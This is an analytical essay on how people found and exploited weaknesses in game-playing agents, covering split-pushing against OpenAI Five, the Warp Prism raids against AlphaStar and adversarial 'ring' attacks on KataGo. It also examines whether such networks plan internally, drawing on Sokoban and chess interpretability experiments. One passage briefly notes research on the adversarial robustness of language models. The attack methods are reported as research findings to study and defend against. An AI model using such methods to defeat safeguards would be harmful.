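The alternative was split-pushing, which means attacking in several lanes instead of gathering the team in one. Suppose OpenAI Five's heroes are marching down the middle lane together while one human player attacks a tower in the top lane and another attacks one in the bottom lane. If all five AI heroes go to the top lane, the player there leaves and the one at the bottom keeps attacking. If they split up to defend both towers, the humans may be able to catch one of them alone. If they ignore both attacks, the two sides race to destroy buildings.

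The Swedish player Wagamama led one of the early winning teams. According to Vice, other players concluded from that game that OpenAI Five handled split-pushing badly. They also noticed that it never tried to "deny" a tower, which means destroying one's own tower when it is about to fall so that the enemy gets less gold. Wagamama encouraged them by pointing out that the bots were locked: "They are not learning, but we humans are."

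The team that won ten games relied on split-pushing. ONE Esports, an esports news site, describes its method without naming the team:

- **Avoiding team fights.** Its players attacked in one lane and kept away from OpenAI Five's group.
- **Cutting creeps.** They killed the system's creeps before these reached the human base. Dota 2 makes buildings much harder to damage when no enemy creeps are nearby, so OpenAI Five's heroes could stand in front of a building and achieve very little.
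- **Using invisibility.** They escaped from ambushes, attacked a building, and disappeared again.
- **Buying items for damaging buildings.** OpenAI Five was slow to defend its ancient. Once the path to it was open, the humans could destroy it before the system reacted.

Cutting creeps slows OpenAI Five's attack, which gives the humans time to win the race for buildings, and invisibility lets them take part in that race without fighting. This account is second-hand and doesn't show how often each tactic mattered, but it is consistent with Brockman's advice and with what Wagamama's game had shown.

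This tactic also resembles the creep pulling of 2017. In both cases, people won by controlling where the creeps went and avoiding the fights the program was so good at.

OpenAI's developers confirmed some of these weaknesses in a question-and-answer session that one of them, nadipity, started on Reddit while the Arena was still open. They agreed that the system had problems with invisibility. They also said it was much worse at placing wards than they had expected, which supports N0tail's complaint about how OpenAI Five dealt with vision. One developer thought it had placed them better the previous August. Players had seen it drop four wards in the same spot, and the developers guessed that it was making room for more valuable items.

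According to the same developers, the system still favoured moving as a group of five because this worked so well. But it had practised only against itself, so it had faced only opponents who were just as good at fighting as a group. One developer thought it therefore underestimated how strong such an attack would be against people.

Brockman said after the event that nobody had found the easy exploits that hand-written game bots have. OpenAI had an interest in saying so, but the evidence supports it. GamesBeat reports that the 115 players who beat OpenAI Five had an average rating of 6,500, far above a typical player's. In 2017, OpenAI had put 58% of players below 3,000. Irpan was right that somebody would find a strategy the system couldn't handle, but skill mattered more than he had expected. A strong team could learn to beat OpenAI Five reliably, but reading about the method apparently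 wasn't enough for an ordinary player to copy it.

### MaNa and the Warp Prism

AlphaStar's best-known defeat was a single game against MaNa in January 2019. DeepMind showed recordings of AlphaStar's ten December wins on a live stream, and MaNa then played live against a new agent that, unlike the earlier ones, had to move a camera around the map. The agent began well, and viewers who studied the replay thought its early raids had put it ahead in income and army strength.

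MaNa then used a Warp Prism, a flying transport, to attack the agent's base. It dropped a few ground units, which started doing damage, and the agent turned its whole army around to stop them. MaNa picked the units up and flew away before the army could trap them. When the army set out again, the Warp Prism came back.

MaNa could time these attacks because he had an Observer, an invisible scout, watching the army. A commentator on the stream said AlphaStar either didn't know about the Observer or didn't care. Synced's *GG! DeepMind Struts Its StarCraft Strength; Humans Strike Back* reports that the agent made the same mistake "over and over again" and the repeated retreats slowed its economy. The article describes the same pattern, though it credits MaNa's Stalkers with luring the army back and doesn't mention the Warp Prism.

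While the agent's army walked back and forth, MaNa built a force of Immortals, heavy ground units that do well against the agent's Stalkers. When he attacked, the agent's army hesitated between fighting and retreating, and he won.

The agent kept its army together and responded the same way each time, although this had already failed. It could have left a few Stalkers at home and sent the others forward, or split its army to surround the Warp Prism when it had the transport cornered. Human players routinely do both.

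One game isn't enough to show how reliable the trick was. MaNa had already played five games against other versions of AlphaStar, so he had some idea of what to expect, but he had never played this agent before, and DeepMind didn't give him a rematch. He might have beaten it every time, or the agent might have won the next game with a different opening.

### The untested question

The later version of AlphaStar, which played on Battle.net in summer 2019, also lost games. Its ratings imply that TLO would have won more than half of his games against it. The results varied with the opponent's race. Vinyals and colleagues report that the Protoss agent won every game against Terran players, although it played few of them.

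Good players could beat AlphaStar, but the Battle.net test doesn't show whether people could have learned to beat it reliably, as one team did with OpenAI Five. Vinyals and colleagues wanted to estimate the agents' strength under stable conditions, and they acknowledge that their test did "not directly measure AlphaStar's susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play".

DeepMind kept AlphaStar anonymous and let the matchmaking system pick its opponents because a rating is supposed to predict results against typical opponents. If players recognise an agent and pass on tips, its rating may fall even though its play hasn't changed. When DeepMind tested an agent from the middle of training, the agent's identity became known after 50 games, and DeepMind stopped the test even though the rating was still rising. For the final agents, it used several accounts at once, partly to make them harder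 to identify.

The same precautions prevented people from playing a known opponent many times, comparing notes and trying again, as Arena players had done a few months earlier. The final agents played only 90 games in total, and a person who lost to one could not ask for a rematch.

There are signs that such practice would have helped. Liu found a narrow range of strategies in the replays, and an opponent who knew about them could have prepared from the first minute. But a predictable plan isn't necessarily weak, and plenty of professionals win with openings that everybody expects.

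The best evidence that AlphaStar became harder to exploit comes from its training league, where the main exploiters practised against the main agents much as a determined human would. Vinyals and colleagues found that these exploiters did worse as training went on. However, the exploiters started from a policy trained to imitate human games and improved by trial and error, over far more games than a person could play. MaNa noticed a weakness during a single game and kept using it until he won. Exploiters that learn so differently could easily miss that kind of weakness, so their failures don't show how AlphaStar would have fared in a public event like OpenAI Five Arena.

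## Does the lack of planning explain those defeats?

MaNa beat AlphaStar by repeatedly flying the same transport to its base, which drew the agent's whole army home each time. The agent may have lost because it had no procedure for working out the consequences of marching back. Programs that plan by searching through possible future moves can test this explanation, since they should be much harder to trick if planning protects against tactics like MaNa's.

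### How exploitable is a player?

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) defines a player's exploitability as how far the best possible reply to its strategy scores above the value of the game, which is the result when both sides play perfectly. In rock-paper-scissors, that value is 0 if a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1.

Suppose a player chooses rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%. An opponent who always plays paper beats the rocks, draws with the papers and loses to the scissors:

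0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.1

Always playing rock would earn 0, and always playing scissors would earn −0.1, so paper is the best reply and the player's exploitability is 0.1 per round. The same player breaks even against opponents who choose the three moves equally often, so an average record, such as OpenAI Five's 99.4% win rate in the Arena, doesn't reveal such a weakness.

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks each option with probability one third has zero exploitability without thinking ahead. How well planning works against an opponent depends on how accurately the player predicts the opponent's moves, and a wrong prediction can do harm. A player who always plays paper because they predict rock every round loses 1 per round to an opponent who switches to scissors.

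In principle, training alone can also remove exploitability. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) warns that simple self-play can fail catastrophically. In fictitious play, however, each new policy is the best reply to the average of all earlier ones, and the exploitability of that average shrinks towards zero. AlphaStar's league extended this idea, but the guarantee of convergence holds only with exact best replies and very many rounds.

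Go and StarCraft II are too large for anyone to compute the best reply to a program's policy, so researchers freeze the policy and train an attacker against it. The attacker's success gives a minimum for the program's exploitability, since a better attacker might exist. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), which describes an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker, explains why training an attacker is easier than training the agent. An opponent that never changes is effectively part of the environment, so the attacker has a single-player problem that a small network can solve.

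### Five possible causes

| Possible cause | What it predicts | Defeats that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play never produced the situation | play breaks down in unusual situations, and training on them helps | the early magic wand, creep pulling, split-pushing |
| The weights stayed fixed while people learned | a trick that works once keeps working | ten straight wins in the Arena |
| Strategies beat each other in circles | the trick fails against ordinary good players | creep pulling, perhaps |
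| Hand-written parts were weak | the trick targets something the network didn't control | invisibility |
| The agent didn't work out consequences when choosing | the harm is easy to foresee, and search prevents it | the Warp Prism, slow defence of the ancient |

A defeat can have several causes. The magic wand is the clearest case of missing experience. The problems with invisibility seem to come at least partly from the scripts that handled OpenAI Five's purchases. Because the network didn't control these purchases, it could not buy more items that reveal hidden heroes, even if it foresaw the next ambush.

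Fixed weights explain why a trick keeps working in later games, but not why it works the first time. They also don't fully explain MaNa's win. AlphaStar's LSTM carried information through the whole game, so the agent could in principle have responded differently to the third raid than to the first without any change to its weights.

The defeat involving the Warp Prism is the one that a lack of planning best explains. A player who thought ahead would see that the transport would leave before the army got home. But an agent might also make this mistake because it had rarely met such raids in training, and a replay doesn't show which was the cause. The effect of planning is easier to test in Go, where researchers can vary how much a program searches without changing its network.

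### Beating a Go program that searches

KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang and colleagues attacked it. Like AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, it learned by playing against itself, but unlike them it searches through possible continuations before every move, as AlphaGo did. The usual measure of search is the number of visits per move. Each visit adds about one position to the tree of continuations.

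Wang and colleagues kept KataGo's weights fixed and trained an attacker on games against it. The attacker could query KataGo's network for its move in any position, but could not see the weights. It first played early versions of KataGo without search, then harder opponents as it improved.

The first attacker learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and its training took 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. A hand-written rule against early passing stopped the attack completely.

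The researchers then trained a second attacker against KataGo with that rule in place. This attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then captures the whole ring. It won all 1,000 test games when KataGo played without search, and 97% when KataGo used 4,096 visits, where KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. At ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

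The attacker can beat KataGo but loses to human amateurs, whom KataGo beats easily. AlphaStar's designers worried about this rock-paper-scissors pattern, and here it occurs with a program that plays far above human level.

Search probably helped so little because it relies on the network to score the positions it reaches. KataGo usually put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before it lost the ring. If the network misjudges the ring in almost every position, a search through thousands of those positions will mostly return the same wrong answer. The search gets the right answer when it reaches the capture, which larger searches do more often.

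People can use the trick too. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of his online games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would normally leave him no chance. The Arena team that won ten games in a row had also found a method that a fixed program could not answer, but KataGo lost even though it searched ahead on every move.

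### Defences and more search

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences. The first, which KataGo's developer had already adopted, was to start a small share of the training games from hand-made positions containing rings. For the second, the researchers alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. For the third, they built a new Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of network, in case KataGo's type caused the weakness.

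Each defended program then faced attackers trained specifically against it. The table compares them with Wang and colleagues' results for the undefended program:

| Defending program | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, undefended | none | 100% |
| KataGo, undefended | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, undefended | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo trained on hand-made positions | 65,536 | 56% |
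| KataGo after nine rounds, against the last round's attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, against a new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, against the same new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All the attacks in the table used some version of the ring. Small changes to its size or contents could beat a program that had learned to handle earlier versions, though humans find all the versions about equally easy to handle. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated attack that gets KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. The attack won 91% of games at 512 visits but did worse against larger searches.

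Search helped most after training had dealt with the known attacks. Going from 512 to 4,096 visits almost eliminated the new attacker's wins against the program that had been through nine rounds of extra training, but 4,096 visits barely protected the undefended KataGo. This is possibly because the extra training made the network's judgement of rings less consistently wrong, so search could correct more of its errors. The last round's attacker, which had trained for longer, still won 42% of its games against a much larger search.

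Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the underlying cause, since the weakness appears in several Go programs and in both types of network. A program whose only opponent shares its weaknesses is unlikely to explore positions that would expose them. By this account, KataGo and OpenAI Five failed for the same reason, although only KataGo planned.

### Search when information is hidden

Go players see the whole board, so these results may not carry over to games with a fog of war. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (Rubin, 2026) examines a closer case, the card game Legends of Code and Magic, in which players can't see each other's hands. Like AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, the game's champion program, ByteRL, runs a recurrent network and doesn't search.

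Rubin built an agent that considers several plans for its turn. It makes many guesses about the opponent's hidden cards, simulates the opponent's next turn for each guess, and picks the plan with the best average result. Rubin then trained attackers against ByteRL and against two versions of this agent. Equally good players would each win 50% of their games.

| Defending program | Attacker's win rate after training |
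|---|---|
| ByteRL, no search | 90.1% |
| Search with 16 guesses | 61.9% |
| Search with 64 guesses | 69.3% |

Search seems to have removed half or more of the attacker's advantage. This is the best evidence that planning would have helped AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, but the searching agents used a different network from ByteRL's, which may account for some of the improvement. The agent that searched more was also easier to exploit, so the benefit doesn't simply grow with the amount of planning.

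Language models show a broadly similar pattern. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that attacks on them succeeded less often when the models reasoned more before answering, at least on tasks with unambiguous rules.

Planning would probably have made AlphaStar and OpenAI Five harder to exploit, but it is much too strong to say that it would have prevented their defeats. That claim is most plausible for OpenAI Five's slow defence of its ancient, the building whose destruction ends the game. Once the ancient is under attack and the defenders are far away, simulating the next half minute would show the game ending.

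MaNa's raids would have been harder for a search to handle. Marching home hurt AlphaStar mainly by slowing its economy and giving MaNa time to build Immortals, and both effects took minutes to matter. A shorter simulation would have depended on the value function to detect them, just as KataGo's search depends on its network to detect a doomed ring. The search would also have needed to predict MaNa's actions well. If it had modelled him as another AlphaStar agent, it might not have predicted that the transport would come back.

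### Looking for weaknesses in a better league

In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (2023), Huang, Wu and colleagues at Tencent tried to make a StarCraft II agent more robust without adding search. They began with the replays of AlphaStar's Battle.net games and found that Grandmaster players had beaten it easily with uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush. AlphaStar rarely scouted well enough to anticipate them.

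The cannon rush was among the 17 strategies that Vinyals and colleagues had tested their main agents against. Improving against agents that imitate a strategy evidently doesn't guarantee that an agent won't lose to people who are good at it.

Huang and colleagues also question whether the falling success of AlphaStar's exploiters shows that it was robust. They saw the same decline when they rebuilt AlphaStar's league, but suggest it happened because the exploiters were becoming less able to find weaknesses. An exploiter that starts from ordinary human play and tries things freely is less and less likely to find a way to beat a strong agent, even if the agent still has the weakness.

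Their own system, ROA-Star, made two main changes:

- **Directed exploiters.** Some exploiters copied the current main agent and practised one of its most successful build orders until they could beat it with better execution. Others learned build orders that the main agent carried out badly, which made them more likely to discover neglected strategies.
- **Opponent modelling.** A separate network used what the agent had seen to estimate which units the opponent had, what it was researching and where its key buildings stood. The agent received this network's internal summary as an extra input and earned a reward when scouting made the estimates more accurate.

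The second change helps the agent estimate the parts of the current game it can't see, but it still doesn't simulate the results of its own actions. Adding opponent modelling and the scouting reward to the rebuilt AlphaStar raised its win rate against one Stalker strategy from 22% to 52%, and against three other strategies by 6 to 10 percentage points.

After ten days of training, Huang and colleagues tested both main agents against every saved player from the two leagues. The rebuilt AlphaStar won 70% of its games on average, but only 1% against its hardest opponent. ROA-Star won 84% on average and 44% against its hardest opponent. The comparison somewhat favours ROA-Star, because the rebuilt AlphaStar had never trained against ROA-Star's exploiters and had far less training than the original.

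ROA-Star was also tested in a way that AlphaStar never was. After 50 days of training, it played 20 games against each of three professionals, in two sessions a week apart. The players could watch replays between games, and Huang and colleagues encouraged them to look for weaknesses. Two of the players chose to be paid three times as much for a win as for a loss.

| Opponent | World ranking among Protoss players | ROA-Star's wins and losses |
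|---|---|---|
| Jieshi | 19 | 10–10 |
| Cyan | 25 | 12–8 |
| MacSed | 39 | 10–10 |
| herO | 2 | 3–2, in two short matches |

Huang and colleagues conclude that nobody found a strategy that beat ROA-Star continually. The results support this, but they also show that the professionals were learning. ROA-Star led all three after five games, but Jieshi and MacSed then drew level, each winning more than half of the remaining games. Twenty games are too few to show whether they would have gone on to win reliably. All the games also took place on one map, with both sides playing Protoss.

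A better league doesn't always help this much. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a trained exploiter succeeded about 94% of the time against a league-trained agent in another two-player game, although it concludes that league training improved robustness. More recent work on StarCraft II with language models doesn't include a comparable test. *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (2025), for example, evaluates its agents against other agents and the game's built-in bots.

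### Skill bought with experience

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet calls OpenAI Five "very brittle" because "non-champion human players" found ways to beat it reliably within days. More broadly, he argues that developers can reach almost any level of skill at a known task by building in human knowledge or supplying huge amounts of training data. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns knowledge and experience into new skills, which a high score at one game doesn't measure.

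To show that a system can be skilled without being intelligent, Chollet imagines a program that stores situations in a table, each with a good action. When it meets a new situation, it finds the most similar one in the table and takes the action stored with it. With enough data, it could play any video game well, but it would fail whenever the most similar stored situation was a poor guide. Chollet thinks the deep learning systems of the time worked in much the same way. His table is an extreme version of the stored estimate described earlier.

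His description of the Arena is somewhat unfair. Only one team clearly found a method that worked repeatedly. People also lose to strategies they haven't seen before. Team Secret lost its first game against OpenAI Five, and TLO and MaNa lost all their December games against AlphaStar. These professionals don't lack general ability, so losing to something unfamiliar doesn't prove a lack of it.

This reply does not refute Chollet's point, which is about how much experience a player needs to recover. Team Secret won its next two games. OpenAI's one-on-one bot needed more training to deal with the magic wand, and OpenAI Five could not learn from the Arena while its weights stayed fixed.

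Adding search would not answer Chollet's criticism either. His example of skill without general ability is Deep Blue, the chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching enormous numbers of positions. KataGo also fits his argument, since it combines vast experience with search and still loses to a trick that an amateur can learn to avoid.

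## Did the networks look ahead internally?

To test whether OpenAI Five had learned to look ahead, its developers trained small additional networks to read predictions about the next few minutes from its hidden state. Many of the predictions came true, and Raiman and colleagues concluded that the agent planned 30 to 90 seconds ahead. Accurate predictions alone don't show this, because an agent plans only if its expectations about the future influence what it does. Researchers have tested for that influence in networks that play Sokoban and chess by altering a network's internal state and seeing how its play changes.

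### Reading the future from the hidden state

A hidden-state decoder is a small network that takes the LSTM's hidden state as its input and outputs a prediction. Raiman and colleagues trained decoders to predict:

- which enemy buildings a hero would help destroy, and which of its own team's buildings the enemy would destroy;
- which parts of the map a hero would reach;
- rewards from kills, penalties for dying, and future gold;
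- how a hero's wealth would rank within its team;
- which team would win.

To train a decoder, the researchers needed a correct answer for every moment of play, called a label. But the 34-second slices of training data rarely contained the fall of a tower that the heroes were only starting to approach. The researchers dealt with this using the formula

yₜ = max(γ·yₜ₊₁, xₜ)

Here xₜ is 1 if the event happens on the next step and 0 otherwise, yₜ is the label, and γ is 1 − 1/900. The label is 1 just before a tower falls, and it gets smaller the further back one goes:

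| Time until the tower falls | Label |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 1.00 |
| 30 seconds | 0.78 |
| 60 seconds | 0.61 |
| 90 seconds | 0.47 |
| 5 minutes | 0.08 |

If a slice ends before the event, the decoder's own prediction at the end of the slice replaces the missing label, much as in value function training. Suppose a tower will fall 60 seconds after the slice starts and 26 seconds after it ends. A well-trained decoder outputs about 0.81 at the end of the slice, and the formula discounts this to 0.61 at the start. For kills and other rewards that can add up, the researchers used a sum instead of the maximum: yₜ = γ·yₜ₊₁ + xₜ. For the winner, they set γ to 1 so that the label didn't fade.

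Raiman and colleagues tested the building decoders on 1,000 self-play games. They counted any output above a threshold as a prediction that the building would fall, and chose the threshold using 4,000 other games. They measured recall, which is the share of actual events that a decoder predicted, and the F1 score, which also penalises false alarms. Both improved as the agent trained. Predictions about the team's own attacks peaked at about version 10,000 of the agent, while predictions about the enemy's attacks kept improving until training ended at version 56,000.

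The researchers also found that correct predictions first appeared earlier in agents with more training. They based the figure of 30 to 90 seconds on these results and the games against OG.

The figure depends partly on the method. Because the labels fade, a threshold of 0.5 would stop even a perfect decoder from reporting a tower's fall more than 83 seconds in advance. Frequent false alarms lower a decoder's F1 score but make its lead times look better, because some early predictions will be right by luck.

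Berner and colleagues had versions of Rerun, the agent that OpenAI trained from scratch after the match, from successive stages of training estimate who was winning at every point in the first game against OG. Version 5,000 was still a weak player but could already recognise some situations that tend to lead to a win. Later versions gave estimates close to OpenAI Five's, although the two agents had trained separately, which suggests that the estimates reflect real features of the game.

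### Attacks that the heroes abandoned

Berner and colleagues report that when Gyrocopter and Crystal Maiden attacked the bottom tower in that first game, the decoders' predictions for the two heroes rose, then fell back to zero when the human defenders came. Creeps soon destroyed the tower, but zero was still correct because each prediction concerned only that hero's own part in destroying it.

In the second game, the decoders predicted an attack on a tower at the top of the map. OpenAI Five's heroes reached it 27 seconds later, and the decoders then also predicted an attack on a tower on the left side of OG's base. After another 36 seconds, one of OG's heroes came to defend that tower, and the decoders stopped predicting a continued attack.

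Stored estimates would produce the same readings in both episodes as a plan that the agent dropped once it became too dangerous. They are enough to make the policy favour retreat when defenders appear. The decoder's output falls too because it has learned that heroes in such situations rarely destroy the tower, so neither the retreat nor the prediction has to cause the other.

A third episode is even harder to read as a fixed plan. All five heroes attacked a tower in the middle lane and had almost destroyed it when a few defenders arrived. Most of the attackers chased the defenders a fair distance away, and the predicted chance that they would help destroy the tower fell. The attackers may have judged the kills more valuable, or they may have been doing whatever looked best at each moment.

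Raiman and colleagues also describe a hero who narrowly escaped after a decoder predicted its death. This could be foresight, if the network represented the coming death and the hero fled because of it. Low health and nearby enemies could also have separately caused a high risk estimate and triggered a habit of running away.

### What else makes the future predictable?

A decoder might do the predicting itself. The hidden state contains a lot of information about the present, and anyone who sees five heroes walking towards a damaged tower can guess that they will attack it. Raiman and colleagues used decoders with several layers, which can combine such facts into a forecast that the agent never made. The decoders' predictions improved as the agent trained, which shows that the agent's learning added useful information to the hidden state, but that information could have been a better description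 of the present.

The usual check is to train a second decoder on the raw input and compare the two. Raiman and colleagues report no such comparison. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) applies a demanding version of this check to an image-generating network that draws the best move on a chessboard. One decoder was trained to predict the opponent's reply and the player's next move from the network's internal activity. A second decoder received a description of the board that included the correct first move, but it did worse. The network's activity therefore contained information about later moves that the second decoder couldn't easily work out from the position.

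Habits also make behavior predictable. Dota 2's creeps don't plan, but they follow a simple rule as they move down their lanes, so it is easy to predict where they will be in half a minute. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) reports that, for recurrent agents in a simulated world with predators, linear decoders could predict an agent's position 50 to 100 steps ahead. The researchers took this as evidence that the agents could plan. But the agents also often returned to where they had started, and this routine would make them easier to predict whether or not they planned.

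A network may forecast future events without using the forecast to choose its actions. This could have happened in OpenAI Five, because its policy and value function shared an LSTM. Towers, kills and deaths all carried rewards, so the value function needed information about them, and training would have put that information into the LSTM's hidden state even if the policy ignored it.

Training the decoders contributed little to the information they read from the LSTM. Training normally uses errors in a network's output to adjust all the layers that produced it. OpenAI prevented the decoders' errors from changing the LSTM, except for those of the decoder that predicted the winner, which it gave a very small weight. The decoders for buildings could therefore only use information the LSTM already contained. The winner decoder may have added slightly to the network's information about who would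 win.

Two predictions affected OpenAI Five's play, but only through hand-written programs. The drafting program used the predicted winner to choose heroes, and the buying script used each hero's predicted wealth rank to decide who should buy shared items such as wards. Neither shows that the policy used a forecast to decide whether to attack.

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) found clear signs of unused information in language models in *Represented but Not Used*. They had three models navigate a small grid with hidden obstacles, and trained a simple decoder, called a linear probe, to rank the possible moves from a model's hidden state. In 34% to 58% of situations, depending on the model, the probe picked the best move while the model preferred a worse one. The reverse happened in less than 2% of situations.

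The researchers then altered the hidden states. Shifting them in the direction the probe had learned had small, inconsistent effects. Changes that copied how the states naturally differ between good and bad actions worked better. In a second task, shopping on a simulated website, these changes helped raise one model's score from 0.358 to 0.452.

OpenAI Five probably left less information unused than these language models did, because it trained on a single game for so long and would have earned more reward by using an accurate forecast. That is a guess about what training achieved, though, and decoding alone can't confirm it.

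### An experiment that could tell the difference

Suppose OpenAI Five's heroes are walking to the top tower. A researcher could leave the network's input unchanged but edit its hidden states so that the decoders predict an attack on the bottom tower. If the heroes then walked to the bottom lane instead, the hidden states would contain an intention that controls their behaviour. Random edits of the same size should not have this effect.

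Testing for look-ahead requires a further experiment, because an agent can have an intention without considering its results. The researcher would edit a predicted consequence, such as enemy heroes arriving at the tower in ten seconds, without changing the hidden state's information about where those heroes are now. If the agent then became less likely to attack, the prediction would be influencing its choice.

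Erasing the hidden state in the middle of an attack would test whether the agent stores its intention from one step to the next. If the heroes carried on as before, the network was probably choosing its actions afresh from its input at every step. A change in behaviour would be harder to interpret, because the test would also erase stored information about enemies.

The decoder study includes none of these edits, and Berner and colleagues' analysis of the OG games also uses only decoding. Both cover only OpenAI Five, so they provide no evidence about AlphaStar's hidden state.

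### Changing a route in Sokoban

A plan is easier to recognise in Sokoban, where it consists of the routes along which the agent will push its boxes. Guez and colleagues built a Sokoban agent that later researchers studied, and its design also suits such experiments. It is a convolutional LSTM whose hidden state forms a grid matching the board, so each square has its own set of numbers. The network runs through its three layers three times before every move.

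Guez and colleagues gave this network extra thinking time and found that it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. This test measured only the network's behaviour, and they changed nothing inside it.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues edited the agent's route directly. They first trained linear probes to predict, from the network's activations for each square, whether the agent would step there again and from which direction. Probes given only the visible board did far worse, so the first probes' accuracy came partly from the network's own computation.

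The researchers then built levels with a short route and a long one. Left alone, the agent took the short route. The researchers edited the hidden state in two places:

1. On squares along the short route, they added the pattern that the probe associated with never stepping there.
2. At the entrance to the long route, they added the pattern for stepping in that direction.

The agent switched to the long route and solved the level in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer edited. Random patterns of similar size succeeded in about 30% of cases on average, though the results varied widely. Similar edits to a box's route worked in 56% to 81% of cases. The edits supplied only the entrance to the long route, so the network had to fill in the rest, and the plan decoded by the probes changed to match.

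These were simple levels made by hand. In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues made similar edits on difficult standard levels and compared how well each probe predicted the future with how often editing the same information changed the agent's behaviour as intended:

| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Edits that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will move | 86.4 | 49.3% |
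| Direction in which the agent will move | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Which box the agent will push next | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Which target it will fill next | 54.3 | 4.6% |

The second and third probes predict the future quite well, but editing what they read hardly affects the agent, so their accuracy doesn't show that the agent uses that information. The success rate for box edits understates their influence, because the agent often did not follow an edit that would have got a box stuck. When the researchers counted an edit as successful if it worked for any of the three other directions, the rate rose to 82.5%.

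However, a failed edit doesn't prove that the network ignores the information. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) identified 59 channels in the same network's hidden state that store future routes directly. In each of these "path channels", a high value on a square means that a box or the agent will leave that square in a particular direction. Editing the channels for the agent's own movement worked in 53% of cases, compared with 21% for edits using the earlier probe, under the same generous count. The probe had partly relied on channels that merely correlated with the plan.

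The researchers also erased what the path channels had carried over from the previous step, which lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference.

The network builds routes using the connections between its path channels. These connections encode where a box ends up after a push in each direction, which is part of a world model that nobody programmed. The network extends routes square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. If a route runs into a wall, a negative signal spreads back along it and removes its last steps, so another route can form. When two routes compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker. In a level with two equally good routes, cutting the connections responsible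 for this suppression left both active.

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the network kept several plans at once and compared their values. A later study found a limited form of comparison, which mostly favours whichever route connects a box to a target first. The network represents where possible pushes would lead, and changing that representation changes its moves, so model-free training did produce internal look-ahead.

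The agent sometimes gains time to plan by walking in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. The 2024 study found that the agent's decoded plan improved about 60% faster during these detours than at comparable moments. Making the agent pause six times at the start of a level eliminated about three quarters of the early detours.

### Removing a future move in chess

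Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program, normally searches through possible continuations. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) switched the search off and studied only the policy network, which proposes a move after a single pass through 15 layers.

In one of their puzzles, White has to sacrifice a knight on g6. A black pawn captures it, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. A network could choose the sacrifice because it resembles successful ones, or because the network represents the rook's later move. Leela processes each square of the board separately, so the researchers could change its internal activity for h4 alone. They ran the network on a slightly altered position in which the sacrifice no longer worked, copied its activity for h4, and inserted that into the run on the original puzzle.

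Interfering with the square of the player's second move in this way reduced Leela's preference for the correct first move. In the tenth layer, the average effect across all the puzzles was enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The researchers also measured the largest effect from any unrelated square in each puzzle, which was less than a third as large on their scale.

They also found the connection that brings this information back to the first move. Leela has about 1.5 million attention weights, which control how much information passes from one square to another. In more than 10% of puzzles, setting only the weight linking the second move's square to the first move's square to zero was enough to cut a probability of 50% to 18% or less. A probe could predict the player's second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

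These results come from positions where look-ahead was especially likely. The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker network didn't. They also followed only the best line of play and didn't test whether Leela compares it with others. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that Leela can process information up to seven moves ahead and consider more than one line, though how much it does so varies greatly between positions.

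Lin, Jin and colleagues replaced parts of Leela with simpler layers that approximate the same calculations and are easier to interpret (*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, 2026). By intervening on these layers, they traced individual tactical considerations through the network and found that it processes several in parallel.

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats Jenner and colleagues' tests on puzzles that Leela "forgets". It concludes that the network's learned priors, meaning its general preferences among moves, can override what it finds by looking ahead.

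### Would the same thing happen in Dota 2 or StarCraft II?

The Sokoban experiments show that model-free training can produce look-ahead, so OpenAI Five's training method doesn't rule it out. But its network was less suited to look-ahead than the Sokoban agent's. It used a single LSTM layer, run once per step, whose hidden state had no map-like arrangement. When Guez and colleagues replaced the convolutional LSTM in their Sokoban agent with ordinary LSTMs, it solved 74% of levels instead of 99%. An ordinary LSTM also didn't benefit from extra computation time.

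That comparison is only weak evidence against look-ahead in OpenAI Five, because a large enough LSTM might learn things that a small one can't. The convolutional Sokoban agent had 1.29 million parameters, less than a hundredth of OpenAI Five's 159 million.

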